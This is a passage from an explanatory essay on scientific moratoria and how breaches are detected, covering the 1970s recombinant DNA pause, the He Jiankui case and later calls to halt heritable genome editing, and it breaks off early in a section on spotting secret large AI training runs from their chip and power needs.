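A secret state programme was even further out of reach. At the conference's opening session, David Baltimore, one of the letter's signatories, said that military uses of gene splicing would not be discussed. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and within about two years set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes that developed biological weapons under civilian cover. One of its aims was to make disease-causing bacteria resistant to antibiotics, which is close to the first type of experiment in the letter. Western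 governments learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one institute, defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

It is unclear whether Soviet weapons scientists did any of the forbidden experiments between July 1974 and February 1975. They may not have been able to, because Soviet molecular biology was well behind American work and the programme was just getting started. But Western biologists could not have known either way, because their detection probability, *d*, was close to zero for a closed institute that did not publish, ask them for plasmids or send its staff to talk with colleagues at Cold Spring Harbor. Hearing nothing about such work should not have changed how strongly they suspected it.

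### How rules replaced the pause

About 150 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California on 24 February 1975. Nearly a third came from outside the United States, and 16 were journalists, who agreed not to publish until the meeting ended. Berg and the other organisers wanted an agreement on how to resume the work. Watson, who regretted signing the letter, wanted to lift the pause with or without rules. Others disagreed about which experiments were dangerous, because almost nobody had measured the risks.

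On the last evening of the conference, lawyers told the scientists that they might be personally liable if someone fell ill. The organisers worked late into the night on a proposal and presented it in the morning. It sorted experiments into four levels of risk and matched each to a level of containment, from ordinary precautions for frog genes in bacteria up to strict isolation for cancer genes in a human virus. It deferred a few experiments altogether. Nearly everyone accepted the proposal, and an NIH advisory committee that met as the conference ended adopted it as interim rules for government-funded research.

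The letter's conditions had been only partly met. According to Berg and Singer, there were still "few data on which to base a scientifically defensible judgment". Nobody had shown that the experiments were safe, but the participants had agreed on ways to keep the organisms from spreading, which the letter had offered as an alternative. These measures were ready to replace the pause when it ended, whereas the nuclear moratorium had expired with only a promise to give notice before testing resumed.

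The NIH issued full guidelines on 23 June 1976. They combined physical containment, which keeps organisms inside the laboratory, with biological containment, which makes them unlikely to survive if they get out.

| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| P1 | Standard practice for handling microbes |
| P2 | Some extra care, such as avoiding airborne droplets |
| P3 | Air pressure kept low so that air flows into the laboratory |
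| P4 | Airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on leaving |
| EK1 | The standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, which rarely settles in the gut |
| EK2 | A weakened strain, with about one bacterium in 100 million expected to survive outside |
| EK3 | A weakened strain that researchers have also tested by feeding it to animals |

When a laboratory uses both physical and biological containment, both must fail for an accident to cause harm. If it releases a million bacteria of an EK2 strain, there is only about a 1 per cent chance that any will survive.

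The guidelines also created some of the checks that the pause had lacked. The scientist in charge of a project had to supervise safety and report problems to the NIH and to a university committee. The university had to file a memorandum of agreement describing the work. Researchers could use only plasmids that the NIH had certified. The NIH could withdraw its money from anyone who broke the rules, a serious threat because it paid for most of the research. But it had no such power over companies. Cook-Deegan reports that privately funded scientists followed the guidelines voluntarily, though critics at a public hearing in 1976 doubted that this would last.

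Some outsiders thought scientists should not write their own rules. In the summer of 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, imposed a three-month halt. A board of residents, including a nun and an engineer, visited laboratories and heard more than 100 hours of testimony. Early in 1977 the city let the work resume under a local law based on the NIH guidelines. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills to regulate the research, but none became law.

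### Three cases under the new rules

The guidelines left records of who had permission to do what, so accusations became easier to check. Three cases became well known.

#### Insulin at UCSF

In January 1977 Axel Ullrich, a German researcher at UCSF, was trying to clone the rat gene for insulin, in competition with a group at Harvard and others. The best plasmid for the job was pBR322, which Boyer's laboratory had designed. The NIH advisory committee approved it provisionally that month, but the rules also required the NIH director to certify it. Ullrich heard of the approval by telephone and started work, apparently without knowing that approval and certification were separate steps. Peter Seeburg, who was cloning the gene for rat growth hormone, made the same mistake.

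At a meeting on 4 February, Ullrich learned that the plasmid was not certified. He made no new clones but kept studying the ones he had until early March. By then he had confirmed that he had the insulin gene. William Rutter, the head of his department, then called the deputy director of the NIH. Rutter later testified that he had handled the conversation so as "to convey the fact, but not to create a need to disclose". The two men agreed that the laboratory should destroy the bacteria. Ullrich did so on 19 March, and nobody made a formal report.

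The story came out through gossip. In May the chairman of the university's biosafety committee heard rumours that began with a technician, but the committee did not get a full account. On 9 September Nicholas Wade, a reporter for *Science*, called the NIH office responsible for the guidelines. The office's director apparently first heard of the matter from him. Wade's article appeared on 30 September, more than eight months after the work began. A Senate hearing followed, but the university and the NIH took no further action.

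The more serious allegation, that the published clones came from the forbidden plasmid, took much longer to surface. Ullrich's group had announced that it cloned the gene again using pMB9, a plasmid that the NIH certified on 18 April. Some people were suspicious because the group submitted its paper on 9 May, just three weeks later. When the university and the drug company Eli Lilly went to court over the resulting patent, Lilly obtained the laboratory notebooks. Walter Gilbert, who had led the rival group at Harvard, compared the DNA fragments in the notebooks with those in the paper. A cloned fragment begins and ends at partly accidental points, so repeating the experiment should have produced different ends. Three fragments had the same ends as fragments cloned in the forbidden plasmid, and the fourth matched other data from that work.

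In December 1995 a federal court found that the published data had come from pBR322 and that Rutter had not been candid with the Senate. He and Howard Goodman, who ran the laboratory, testified that they had destroyed all the cloned DNA, but in March 1977 they had sent each other registered letters saying that they would keep it. In notes from a call that month to Genentech, the company Boyer had co-founded, Goodman had written, "Lay low. Not approved. Can't apply for patent yet." In 1997 an appeals court reversed the ruling that the patent was unenforceable.

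The breach did not endanger anyone. Tests later suggested that pBR322 was safer than the plasmids researchers were allowed to use, and the NIH certified it in July 1977. But the case is a warning against relying on scientists to report one another. Cook-Deegan thinks news of it in the spring of 1977, when Congress was debating regulation, might have led to stricter laws. So researchers had a shared reason to keep quiet, as did the NIH, which wanted to keep the rules flexible. The American and Soviet governments had behaved similarly when they said little about leaks from each other's underground tests.

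#### A missing document at Harvard

Soon afterwards the Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, used the Freedom of Information Act to look for paperwork on Charles Thomas, a biologist at Harvard Medical School. Thomas had helped write the guidelines but openly called the dangers imaginary. The group found that the NIH had no memorandum of agreement for his experiments. The press reported a second violation, and the NIH suspended his recombinant DNA grants for five months.

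It turned out to be a false alarm. Thomas had filed many other documents, and an agreement had reached Harvard but not the NIH. He had misled the university's safety committee about whether it was holding up his grants, but investigators found that his experiments had always complied with the guidelines. Written records let outsiders check on people they don't know, but they can also make a clerical mistake look like cheating.

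#### Martin Cline's patients

Martin Cline, a blood specialist at the University of California, Los Angeles, wanted to treat inherited blood diseases by putting a working gene into patients' bone marrow cells. He spent more than a year seeking permission from the university's ethics committee. Four outside experts thought the experiment was premature. In July 1980, he treated one patient in Israel and another in Italy. The committee rejected his proposal the day after he finished.

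Cline had promised to cut up the DNA first, so that it would no longer count as recombinant and the guidelines would not apply. He used recombinant DNA anyway, without telling the patients or his collaborators. Rumours spread among specialists and reached W. French Anderson, an NIH scientist also working towards gene therapy. An NIH ethicist telephoned Cline, who denied everything. In September the NIH wrote to UCLA, and in October the *Los Angeles Times* published the story. Cline resigned as head of his department and lost several grants. For three years he had to attach the investigators' report to applications for related work or NIH funding.

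Genentech found a legal way to do what Cline had only pretended to do. The guidelines imposed strict containment on DNA taken from humans and other animals, because it might contain unknown viral genes. In 1977 Boyer arranged for chemists to build an insulin gene from scratch, which avoided those restrictions, and the company used it to produce human insulin in 1978. An artificial gene did avoid the danger of hidden viruses, but treating it differently meant that the rules influenced who won the insulin race.

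#### How long a breach stays hidden

We know only about the breaches that became public, so we cannot estimate what share did, but these cases give some idea of how long it could take. Cline's experiment became public after three months and Ullrich's after more than eight, even though by then there were written rules, local committees and reporters interested in the subject. If a breach early in the pause had taken as long as Ullrich's, it would have become public after Asilomar, when people had less reason to care.

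By 1977, biologists were also more tempted to break the rules, because they were less afraid of the experiments and cloning the insulin gene could bring fame and money. Janet Hopson, who spent 95 days observing Boyer's laboratory, wrote that "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules". The later breaches are therefore not good evidence that people cheated in 1974, when biologists were more afraid of the experiments and didn't have to wait long.

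### Was the pause too narrow?

Critics have argued that the scientists defined the problem in a way that suited them. The letter and the conference dealt with accidental infection and left out weapons, the genetic engineering of people and who would profit. The organisers considered inviting Ethan Signer, an MIT biologist who wanted to discuss these subjects, but did not invite him. The scientists also had an interest in reaching an agreement before Congress acted. Alex Capron, one of the lawyers at Asilomar, told them that weighing the risks against the benefits was up to society.

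The letter gives the critics some support. The experiment that had excited industry, Morrow's work with frog DNA, belonged to the third kind of work, which researchers only had to consider carefully. Cohen and Boyer could therefore sign without giving up their most commercially promising line of research. But signatories did give up some work. Baltimore put aside planned research on polio, and the first type of forbidden experiment covered much of what Cohen might have done with antibiotic resistance.

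Berg replied that human genetic engineering was still far off in 1975, while laboratories were already planning experiments that might make someone ill. He admitted that the participants "had a stake in having the science move forward" and did not want others to write the rules. But he thought they had won the public's trust by raising the alarm themselves, even though doing so somewhat hindered their own work. His reply is a reasonable defence of leaving out gene therapy. It is a weaker defence of leaving out weapons, since the Soviet programme was already under way, although a meeting of biologists in California could have done little about it.

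Watson, by contrast, thought the pause was unwarranted and called it "a silly emotional response". Later experience supported his low estimate of the danger. By February 1978 Berg could point to more than 250 studies with no sign of harm. The NIH relaxed its rules at the end of that year, moved nearly all experiments to the lowest level of concern in January 1980, and made the guidelines voluntary a year later. But nobody knew this in 1974, and finding out more carefully was worth a delay of seven months.

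The pause was probably easier to keep because it was narrow. A small group of scientists were asked to give up a few experiments for a few months, over a danger they would have been the first to suffer. Berg doubted in 2004 that the same approach would work for changing genes that people pass on to their children. The dispute over those changes was about values as well as safety, and he did not expect a conference of scientists to settle it.

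## What have calls to halt heritable genome editing achieved?

Berg doubted that a conference could settle the question of changing inherited genes, but he signed appeals in 2015 and 2019 to hold off. Unlike the 1974 letter, these appeals had to persuade fertility clinics, companies and governments all over the world, most of which had made no commitment.

### Laboratory embryos and pregnancies

Researchers can edit an embryo, watch it grow for a few days and then destroy it, in which case nobody inherits the change. Editing becomes heritable when somebody uses the embryo to start a pregnancy, and nearly all calls for a halt concern only that step. Laboratory work has continued throughout. In a study published in June 2026 and described by the University of Cambridge, researchers edited embryos to learn what the gene NANOG does in early development.

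A halt that still allows laboratory research is easier to accept but harder to check. A team that edits embryos for research already has most of the skills it would need to start a pregnancy. The remaining step, transferring the embryo to a womb, is a routine part of in vitro fertilisation (IVF). According to Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026), IVF led to about 96,000 births in the United States in 2023. An edited embryo looks like any other, so an outsider watching a clinic would see nothing unusual.

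### The appeals of 2015

The editing tool CRISPR-Cas9, which dates from 2012, uses a short piece of RNA to guide a cutting enzyme to a chosen place in the genome. When the cell repairs the cut, it often changes the sequence there. By early 2015 laboratories around the world were using the tool, and biologists had heard rumours that a Chinese group had tried it on human embryos.

In a comment in *Nature* in March 2015, Edward Lanphier, Fyodor Urnov and three colleagues asked scientists to stop editing the DNA of human reproductive cells, even for research. Lanphier ran a company developing gene therapies for patients and feared that alarm about edited babies would damage that field. A week later in *Science*, Berg, David Baltimore, the CRISPR pioneer Jennifer Doudna and 15 others supported laboratory research but wanted to discourage any attempt to start a pregnancy with edited cells while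 society discussed the matter. In April a team in Guangzhou confirmed the rumours by publishing its results from editing embryos that could not have developed into babies.

Baltimore then chaired the Washington summit of December 2015. Its organisers set two conditions for clinical use, safety and broad public agreement. They also said that nobody should start a pregnancy with an embryo edited in research, and that the subject should be reviewed regularly. But they did not call for a moratorium, ask any government for a pledge or say who would decide whether the public agreed. A scientist who thought the technique safe enough could therefore decide for himself that he had met the conditions.

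In a 2017 report, the US National Academies advised against clinical trials of heritable genome editing until research had clarified the risks and benefits. The report also listed conditions under which a trial might be acceptable, such as a compelling medical reason and the lack of a reasonable alternative. Some readers took this list as a prohibition, and others as a set of requirements for going ahead.

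### How He Jiankui stayed hidden

In March 2017 He Jiankui, who taught at a university in Shenzhen, began recruiting couples in which the man had HIV and the woman did not. He planned to disable CCR5 in their embryos, a gene for a protein that most strains of HIV use to enter cells. The embryos had no disease to cure, and clinics could already protect them from the father's infection by washing his sperm. Eight couples joined and one dropped out. Twin girls were born in the autumn of 2018, and a third child, from another couple, in 2019.

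Several scientists abroad knew something of He Jiankui's plan. In April 2018 he wrote to Craig Mello, an American Nobel laureate who advised one of his companies, that a woman was pregnant with an edited embryo. Mello objected and asked not to be kept informed, according to emails that the Associated Press later obtained. He Jiankui had also confided in Stephen Quake, his former supervisor at Stanford, and Matthew Porteus, another Stanford scientist. Both said afterwards that they had raised objections or urged him to get proper ethical approval, and a Stanford inquiry cleared them of taking part.

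None of them alerted the public. They may have felt bound by confidentiality, or assumed that a Chinese hospital had approved the work. They also had no obvious place to report it, because the summit organisers had not asked anyone to report suspicions or named an office to receive them.

The paperwork made the experiment look legitimate. An ethics form dated March 2017 carried the signatures of a committee at a private hospital in Shenzhen. The hospital later said that it suspected forgery and that the committee had never met to discuss the project. Provincial investigators concluded that He Jiankui had forged the ethical review. The consent form described the work as AIDS vaccine development. Chinese rules barred men with HIV from fertility treatment, so the team had other people give blood in the fathers' place. The doctors who transferred the embryos did not know that He had edited them.

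On 8 November 2018, after the twins' birth, He Jiankui's team entered the experiment in China's public register of clinical trials, although researchers are supposed to register a trial before they enrol anyone. Antonio Regalado, a reporter for *MIT Technology Review*, had met He Jiankui in China the month before and become suspicious. Regalado found the entry and published his story on 25 November. The attached data referred to genetic tests on a fetus at 24 weeks, so at least one pregnancy was well advanced. He Jiankui then announced the twins in online videos, two days before an international summit in Hong Kong where he was due to speak.

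The project had run for about 20 months by then, and at least one foreign scientist had known of a pregnancy for seven months. Even this late discovery makes detection look easier than it is, because he wanted recognition, employed a publicist and needed a registration number to publish in a good journal. A clinic that wanted only to please a paying couple would not have registered anything. Suppose someone thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that another group has secretly started such a pregnancy since 2018 and, if so, a 20 per cent chance that the news would have come out. Hearing nothing should lower the first estimate only to about 4 per cent.

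In Hong Kong, Baltimore said that scientists had failed to regulate themselves because of a lack of transparency. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen convicted He and two colleagues of practising medicine illegally. He spent three years in prison and paid a fine of three million yuan, about $430,000, according to Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology’s future uses*. Chinese guidelines already forbade what he had done but carried no specific criminal penalty. Since 2021, implanting edited embryos has been a crime in China, punishable by up to seven years in prison.

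Proper approval does not guarantee disclosure either. In *What China's Gene-Editing Deaths Reveal About Its Biotech Industry*, Qiu (2026) describes a girl in Shanghai who died in March 2025 after an experimental treatment that made non-heritable edits to her cells. A leading hospital had approved the treatment. The researchers published their animal results in *Nature* a year later without mentioning her death, which became public only when *Science* investigated in July 2026.

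### What a child's DNA can show

Nobody independent has ever evaluated the three children, according to The New York Times (2026), so public knowledge of their DNA comes from He. In the data he presented in Hong Kong, one twin had one extra letter in one copy of CCR5 and four missing from the other. Her sister had 15 letters missing from one copy only. None of these changes matches the 32-letter deletion that naturally protects some people from HIV.

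An independent laboratory could test his account by sequencing the children and their parents. Every child has some 60 to 70 single-letter mutations that neither parent carries, but the chance that one of them makes a particular change at a particular place is roughly one in 100 million for each copy of the gene. If investigators checked one suspected letter in a million children, who have two million copies of it, they would expect about 0.02 natural matches. A match would therefore be strong evidence of editing.

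But if investigators did not know which gene to check, they would have to consider more than 60 million new mutations, any of which might be the edit. As with the tremor near Lop Nur, a match is strong evidence only if they already had a lead.

How much a child's DNA shows about editing also depends on the kind of edit. The first row of the table describes He's method. The second and third rows describe two edits that Jerabek, Kim and colleagues made in laboratory embryos at Columbia University (*Efficient base editing and development in human embryos without chromosomal alterations*, 2026).

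| Edit | Child's DNA alone | Child's and both parents' DNA |
|---|---|---|
| Letters lost or added at a cut, as in CCR5 | Suspicious if both copies carry different rare changes at the same place | Strong evidence if neither parent has them |
| A variant not known in nature, as in the cholesterol gene PCSK9 | Suspicious | Strong evidence if neither parent has it |
| A copy of a natural variant, as in the fetal haemoglobin genes | Looks inherited | Strong evidence if neither parent has it |
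| A disease variant changed back to the usual version | Looks normal | Strong evidence only if the parents had no usual version to pass on |

Jerabek and colleagues note that the US National Academies recommend limiting heritable editing to variants that are already common in nature. The limit makes sense for safety, because doctors know how people with those variants fare. But it means the edits most likely to be approved are the hardest to recognise.

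Unintended changes can reveal that a genome has been edited. When the Columbia team edited the haemoglobin genes, it also found changes at 11 of the 14 other sites it checked because they resembled the target. A child with several such changes would have a recognisable pattern in their DNA. With the PCSK9 edit, the team found unintended changes at only one site, in less than 1 per cent of the DNA it read. As the technique improves, it will leave fewer traces.

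Many edited embryos are also mosaics, in which some cells carry the edit and others do not. A blood test on a mosaic child could miss the edit, so a negative result does not rule editing out. A positive result does not show who made the edit or where. After another generation, the edit looks inherited because one parent carries it, so investigators would need DNA from the grandparents. They would also need the family's consent. Testing a child also comes too late to prevent the birth of an edited child, which the appeals were meant to do.

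### The 2019 proposal and the word "moratorium"

In March 2019 Eric Lander, Françoise Baylis and 16 others from seven countries called in *Nature* for a proper moratorium. The signatories included Berg and several inventors of editing tools, among them Emmanuelle Charpentier, Feng Zhang and David Liu. They thought the 2015 statement should have been clear enough, but He Jiankui had gone ahead, and scientists who knew of his plans had not stopped him. They also noted that some readers thought later reports had weakened the demand for public agreement.

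Under their plan, each government would publicly pledge not to allow any pregnancy with edited embryos for a fixed period, perhaps five years. Laboratory research would continue. Once the period ended, a country that wanted to permit a particular use would give public notice and discuss it with other countries for perhaps two years. It could then go ahead if it openly judged that the use was justified and established that its own society broadly agreed. Other countries could keep their bans. An international body, possibly under the World Health Organization (WHO), would advise and inform countries but could not forbid anything.

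The plan dealt with two weaknesses of the nuclear moratorium, its mismatched declarations and its lack of an agreed notice period. Governments' compliance would also have been fairly easy to check, because laws and official approvals are public. A secret clinic would have been as hard to find as before, but it would have been breaking its country's rules.

The presidents of the US National Academy of Sciences, the US National Academy of Medicine and Britain's Royal Society replied in the National Academies' *Statement on Call for Moratorium on and International Governance Framework* (2019). They shared the concerns behind the call and repeated that clinical use would be irresponsible at present. They did not endorse the pledge, but pointed to a new international commission that would define standards for judging proposed trials.

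Other scientists objected to the word "moratorium" for opposite reasons. Baltimore said the summit organisers had deliberately avoided it because people would take it as a firm rule and the field needed to stay flexible. Doudna wrote later in 2019 that moratoria were no longer strong enough and that the world needed regulation. Some critics also asked who would have the authority to lift a moratorium.

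Baltimore's objection is weak against a five-year halt that countries could leave after giving notice. Doudna's is stronger, because courts could not have punished anyone for breaking a pledge that had no law behind it. But a government that had made the pledge would have had a reason to pass such a law. Governments never set up the framework. If they had started a five-year halt in 2019, it would have ended in 2024.

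### A register and a place to report

The WHO set up an expert committee after the He case. In 2019 it began a registry of genome-editing trials, built on its existing database of clinical trials. In 2021 the committee recommended that researchers register only trials that an ethics committee had approved, and that journals and funders require registration. It also proposed a confidential way to report work that might be illegal, unregistered, unethical or unsafe. The academies' commission had proposed a similar system in 2020, which would send reports to the relevant national authorities.

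A registry mainly helps to clear honest researchers. If every legitimate trial is listed, anyone who hears of an unlisted one has good reason to worry. But a registry does little to expose a clinic that keeps its trials secret, and He Jiankui's late entry and forged approval show that a listing can also be misleading.

The reporting channel comes closer to fixing what went wrong in 2018, when people knew and told nobody. Suppose five outsiders hear of a secret pregnancy. If each has a 5 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 23 per cent. If a trusted channel raises each person's chance to 20 per cent, the chance of at least one report rises to 67 per cent. These figures assume that the five decide independently, but friends and collaborators often share reasons for silence, as the researchers at UCSF did in 1977. The WHO also has no power to search a clinic,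 so a report would have to go to a government willing to act on it.

A plan announced openly was easier to stop. In June 2019 Denis Rebrikov, a Russian biologist, told *Nature* that he wanted to start pregnancies with edited embryos. The next month the head of the WHO asked regulators in every country not to allow such work until they had properly considered its implications. In October the Russian health ministry called Rebrikov's plan premature, and no birth has been reported. Rebrikov had said he would seek official approval, so the ministry's opinion mattered more to him than it would have to someone working in secret.

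### Ten more years

On 27 May 2025 three societies representing scientists and companies in cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year global halt to heritable genome editing. In the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025), Bruce Levine, a former president of one of the societies, said that the tools to make the technique safe would not exist for at least that long. The societies asked governments to strengthen their bans. They also wanted scientists who went ahead without approval to be denied money and academic credit, and to have less access to equipment and materials.

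This last idea was already partly in practice. The Broad Institute, which licenses some of the main editing tools, told Undark that its written licences prohibit using them to change the human germline. Such a licence can deter a company with investors and patents to protect, but probably not a clinic prepared to forge an ethics form.

That November, the societies reaffirmed their position in ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing*. This time they wanted the technique to stay off limits until there was robust governance, a compelling medical need and evidence of safety over several generations, starting with long-term studies in primates. Macaques take about four years to reach breeding age, so a study covering three generations could take most of the ten years. The societies did not say what should happen if the ten years ran out before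 the conditions were met.

They were reacting to companies such as Preventive, in San Francisco, which had raised $30 million, according to Fortune (2025). Its backers include Brian Armstrong, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, and Oliver Mulherin, the husband of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The Wall Street Journal reported that Preventive had been quietly working towards the birth of an edited child, in an article excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society, a group critical of heritable editing. People familiar with the conversations told the paper that executives had privately mentioned an interested couple with a genetic disease. In public, the company's co-founder Lucas Harrington presents the technique as valuable only "if proven to be safe", as quoted in *The start-ups dreaming of creating genetically modified babies* (Piquard, 2026).

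Two other companies, Manhattan Genomics and Bootstrap Bio, closed within about a year of starting. Cathy Tie, who co-founded Manhattan Genomics, launched Origin Genomics in New York in March 2026, promising to work only in the United States and under independent ethical review. Stein's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) describes the new company's aim as showing that the benefits of correcting disease genes in embryos outweigh the risks. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup* reports that Tie has also suggested getting around the federal restrictions through state "Right to Try" laws, which let some patients use treatments that regulators have not approved.

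Companies are easier to watch than a lone scientist because they need investors, staff and advisers, some of whom talk to reporters. But a company can also move, and Undark reports concern that one might offer heritable editing in a country with looser laws. No country's law explicitly permits the practice, according to Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026), but many countries' laws do not clearly forbid it.

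South Africa shows how a public document can reveal a change of policy early. Its 2024 research guidelines included a section on heritable editing. Scientists, lawyers and patient groups objected, and the national ethics council withdrew the section in 2025. The council says neither the guidelines nor the law ever authorised heritable editing as a treatment. A national meeting in October 2026 discussed whether to allow it and reached no decision.

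### The Columbia embryos

The study by Jerabek and colleagues, from Dieter Egli's laboratory at Columbia, appeared online on 1 June 2026 and in *Nature* that September. In 2020, Egli's group found that cutting embryo DNA with CRISPR-Cas9 often destroyed long stretches of it or a whole chromosome. For the new study, the team used base editing, which nicks one strand of DNA and chemically changes a single letter.

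Base editing largely avoided this damage. The team checked 117 cells from base-edited embryos, and the chromosomes carrying the two targets were intact in all of them. About a third of the embryos developed normally for several days when the team delivered the editor as a protein, but all 19 embryos that received it as RNA stopped growing early.

Mosaicism remained the main obstacle. Seven of the nine embryos that the team tested cell by cell, at the four-cell stage or later, were mosaics. A clinic can safely remove only a few cells from an embryo for testing, so it cannot be sure what the others contain. Jerabek and colleagues call clinical use "premature" and suggest that editing within 5 to 12 hours of fertilisation might solve the problem. In IOCB Prague's *A study in Nature sheds new light on DNA repair* (2026), Jerabek says the group wanted to understand DNA repair, not to develop a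 method for modifying babies.

Critics doubted that the results would stay in the laboratory. Alexis Komor, a gene-editing researcher in San Diego, told Scientific American that a kind of "gentleman's agreement" had limited embryo editing in American universities and that Egli's team might have broken it. Any such agreement was unwritten, and American groups including Egli's had edited embryos before. The 2015 summit organisers had explicitly supported this kind of research. In *New human embryo editing advances require tough conversations on ethical boundaries*, Knoepfler (2026) accepts the Columbia experiments and wants a temporary moratorium on heritable use alone, which is closer to what most of the appeals requested.

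Komor has a better case about where the work may lead. Nucleus Genomics, a company that screens IVF embryos for disease risks and for traits such as height and intelligence, will support the next stage of Egli's research. The company told The New York Times that it saw itself as a natural route for such techniques into clinics. Better editing also removes one of the reasons scientists gave in 2015 for waiting.

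### The case for going ahead

Supporters of heritable editing argue first from medical need. Most couples at risk of passing on a serious genetic disease can have IVF and choose an unaffected embryo. A few cannot, because every embryo they produce will inherit the disease. According to a 2019 analysis of 19 disorders, cited in Undark, editing might benefit fewer than a dozen American births a year. The academies' commission thought up to 200 couples in India might be in this position because of the blood disease beta thalassaemia, and possibly thousands in sub-Saharan Africa because of sickle cell disease.

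Paula Amato, a fertility specialist who advises Preventive, would start with these couples. If the technique proved safe, she would extend it to women who produce only a few embryos and cannot spare any. But current methods edit embryos before anyone can test them, so a clinic would have to edit the healthy ones too. Urnov, who co-wrote the first appeal of 2015, still thinks screening embryos makes far more sense than a method "we can never truly de-risk".

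Some people doubt that curing disease is the real goal, because there are so few patients. Max Berry, a biotech founder, told a conference in Berkeley in 2025 that editing embryos to cure disease had no real benefit and that the technique was only for enhancement. His audience was interested in smarter children. Editing embryos for intelligence is well beyond present methods, since intelligence involves hundreds or thousands of genes and Egli thinks the limit for one embryo may be about five edits.

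Other supporters argue that editing needs no special prohibition. Donrich Thaldar, a South African legal scholar, argues that the decision is a constitutionally protected reproductive choice, so the state should have to justify any restriction. According to the news report *Reversible Germline Editing Framework Challenges Traditional Ethical* (2026), the bioethicists Peter Sykora and Arthur Caplan argue that new ways of reversing an edit undermine the traditional objection. Reversal might limit harm to later generations, but it would not help a first child whom the original edit had already injured.

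In October 2026, Lainie Friedman Ross and Emily Packard Dawson called in the medical journal *JAMA* for scientific and ethical standards with credible international oversight, according to *Rochester bioethicist urges rules before heritable gene editing advances* (2026). This could suit both sides, because a standard that defines what is forbidden also shows a company what it would have to do to get permission.

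### Can anyone break a halt that nobody adopted?

A single pregnancy with an edited embryo would break the halt that scientists asked for, even if nobody had promised to observe it. But nobody has the job of looking for such pregnancies, and a discreet clinic is unlikely to be noticed. The three children from He's experiment are the only children known to have been born from edited embryos. That is good evidence that no large clinic is openly selling the service, but weak evidence that nobody has done it quietly.

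Defection is harder to define, because He Jiankui had not signed the 2015 statement and so broke no promise by ignoring it. He did deceive patients and doctors and violate Chinese rules, and the court punished him for practising medicine without a licence. The biologists who signed the 1974 letter gave up some of their own work, but few of those who signed the later appeals had any plans to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo, so their restraint was little evidence of anyone else's.

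Such a call also cannot expire in the usual sense. The ten years requested in 2025 will be over on 27 May 2035, but nobody will gain a permission they lacked the day before. The number of people who take the call seriously can change, and there are signs of change in both directions. Investors are now paying for work that most scientists condemned in 2018, while China has made it a crime.

The appeals probably helped bring that about. Because of them, He Jiankui met almost universal condemnation, and the Russian ministry could cite them when it considered Rebrikov's plan. But most clinics had other reasons to hold back, including mosaicism, the risk of lawsuits and the shortage of patients who need the technique. Nobody can tell how many edited children would have been born without the appeals.

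The legal restrictions are different, because people can see when they end. Since December 2015, the US Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering any application to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo, through a clause it must renew in each annual spending law. If Congress leaves the clause out, companies such as Preventive will be able to apply, and anyone who reads the bill will see that the clause is missing.

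## What would a hidden large training run give away?

A clinic can start a forbidden pregnancy with equipment that many other clinics also own, but a large training run needs thousands of scarce chips and as much electricity as a town. A government that suspects a secret run therefore at least has something to look for. Its chances of finding the run depend mostly on how long the cheat will wait for it to finish and on whether the chips have to be in one place.

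### The size of a run

An AI model is a file of numbers called parameters. To train one, a developer runs enormous amounts of text or other data through specialised chips, which adjust the parameters after each batch so that the model predicts the data a little better. Training on one token, a word or piece of a word, takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter. Training a model with *N* parameters on *D* tokens therefore takes about 6*ND* operations, or FLOP. Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, which implies nearly 16 trillion tokens.

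Governments use this total as a stand-in for danger because models trained with more computation tend to be more capable. A developer also knows the total before starting, when nobody can yet test what the model will do. It is an imperfect proxy, as MIRI's *Summary* concedes. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, which wants to halt the development of superhuman AI and has studied how to check such a halt.)

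The EU's AI Act requires safety evaluations for models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and a California law sets transparency rules above 10²⁶. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that would ban training runs above 10²⁴. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares this draft with other proposals, two of which set the ban a thousand times higher, at 10²⁷, which suggests that nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous.

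Take a ban at 10²⁶. Nvidia's H100, the chip that most of this research uses as its unit, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. It spends some of its time waiting for data, so suppose it manages 40 per cent of that. The run then takes

10²⁶ / (0.4 × 10¹⁵) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds

or about 2.9 million chip-days. To finish in 90 days, the developer needs some 32,000 chips. At 1.4 kilowatts each, including servers and cooling, they draw about 45 megawatts, as much as 37,000 American homes.

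Nvidia's newer GB200 is about 2.25 times as fast. Figures in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) imply that each one draws about 1.9 kilowatts, including cooling.

| Run | FLOP | H100s for 90 days | GB200s for 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, as estimated by Epoch AI | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 21,000 (30 MW) | 9,400 (18 MW) |
| The example | 10²⁶ | 32,000 (45 MW) | 14,000 (27 MW) |
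| The highest proposed limit | 10²⁷ | 320,000 (450 MW) | 140,000 (270 MW) |

GPT-5 came out in 2025, and developers publish little about the size of newer runs.

A cheat who trains slowly needs much less hardware. Spread over two years, the example run takes only 4,000 H100s and about 5.5 megawatts, or half as many chips if the developer uses 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 does twice as fast. Beyond a certain length, a slower run is pointless because someone who starts later with better chips, better methods and more money will finish first. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, puts that limit at about four and a half months at today's pace of progress, but at about two years if a treaty had slowed progress down. A successful pause would therefore make small, slow, secret runs more attractive.

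### Searching for the building

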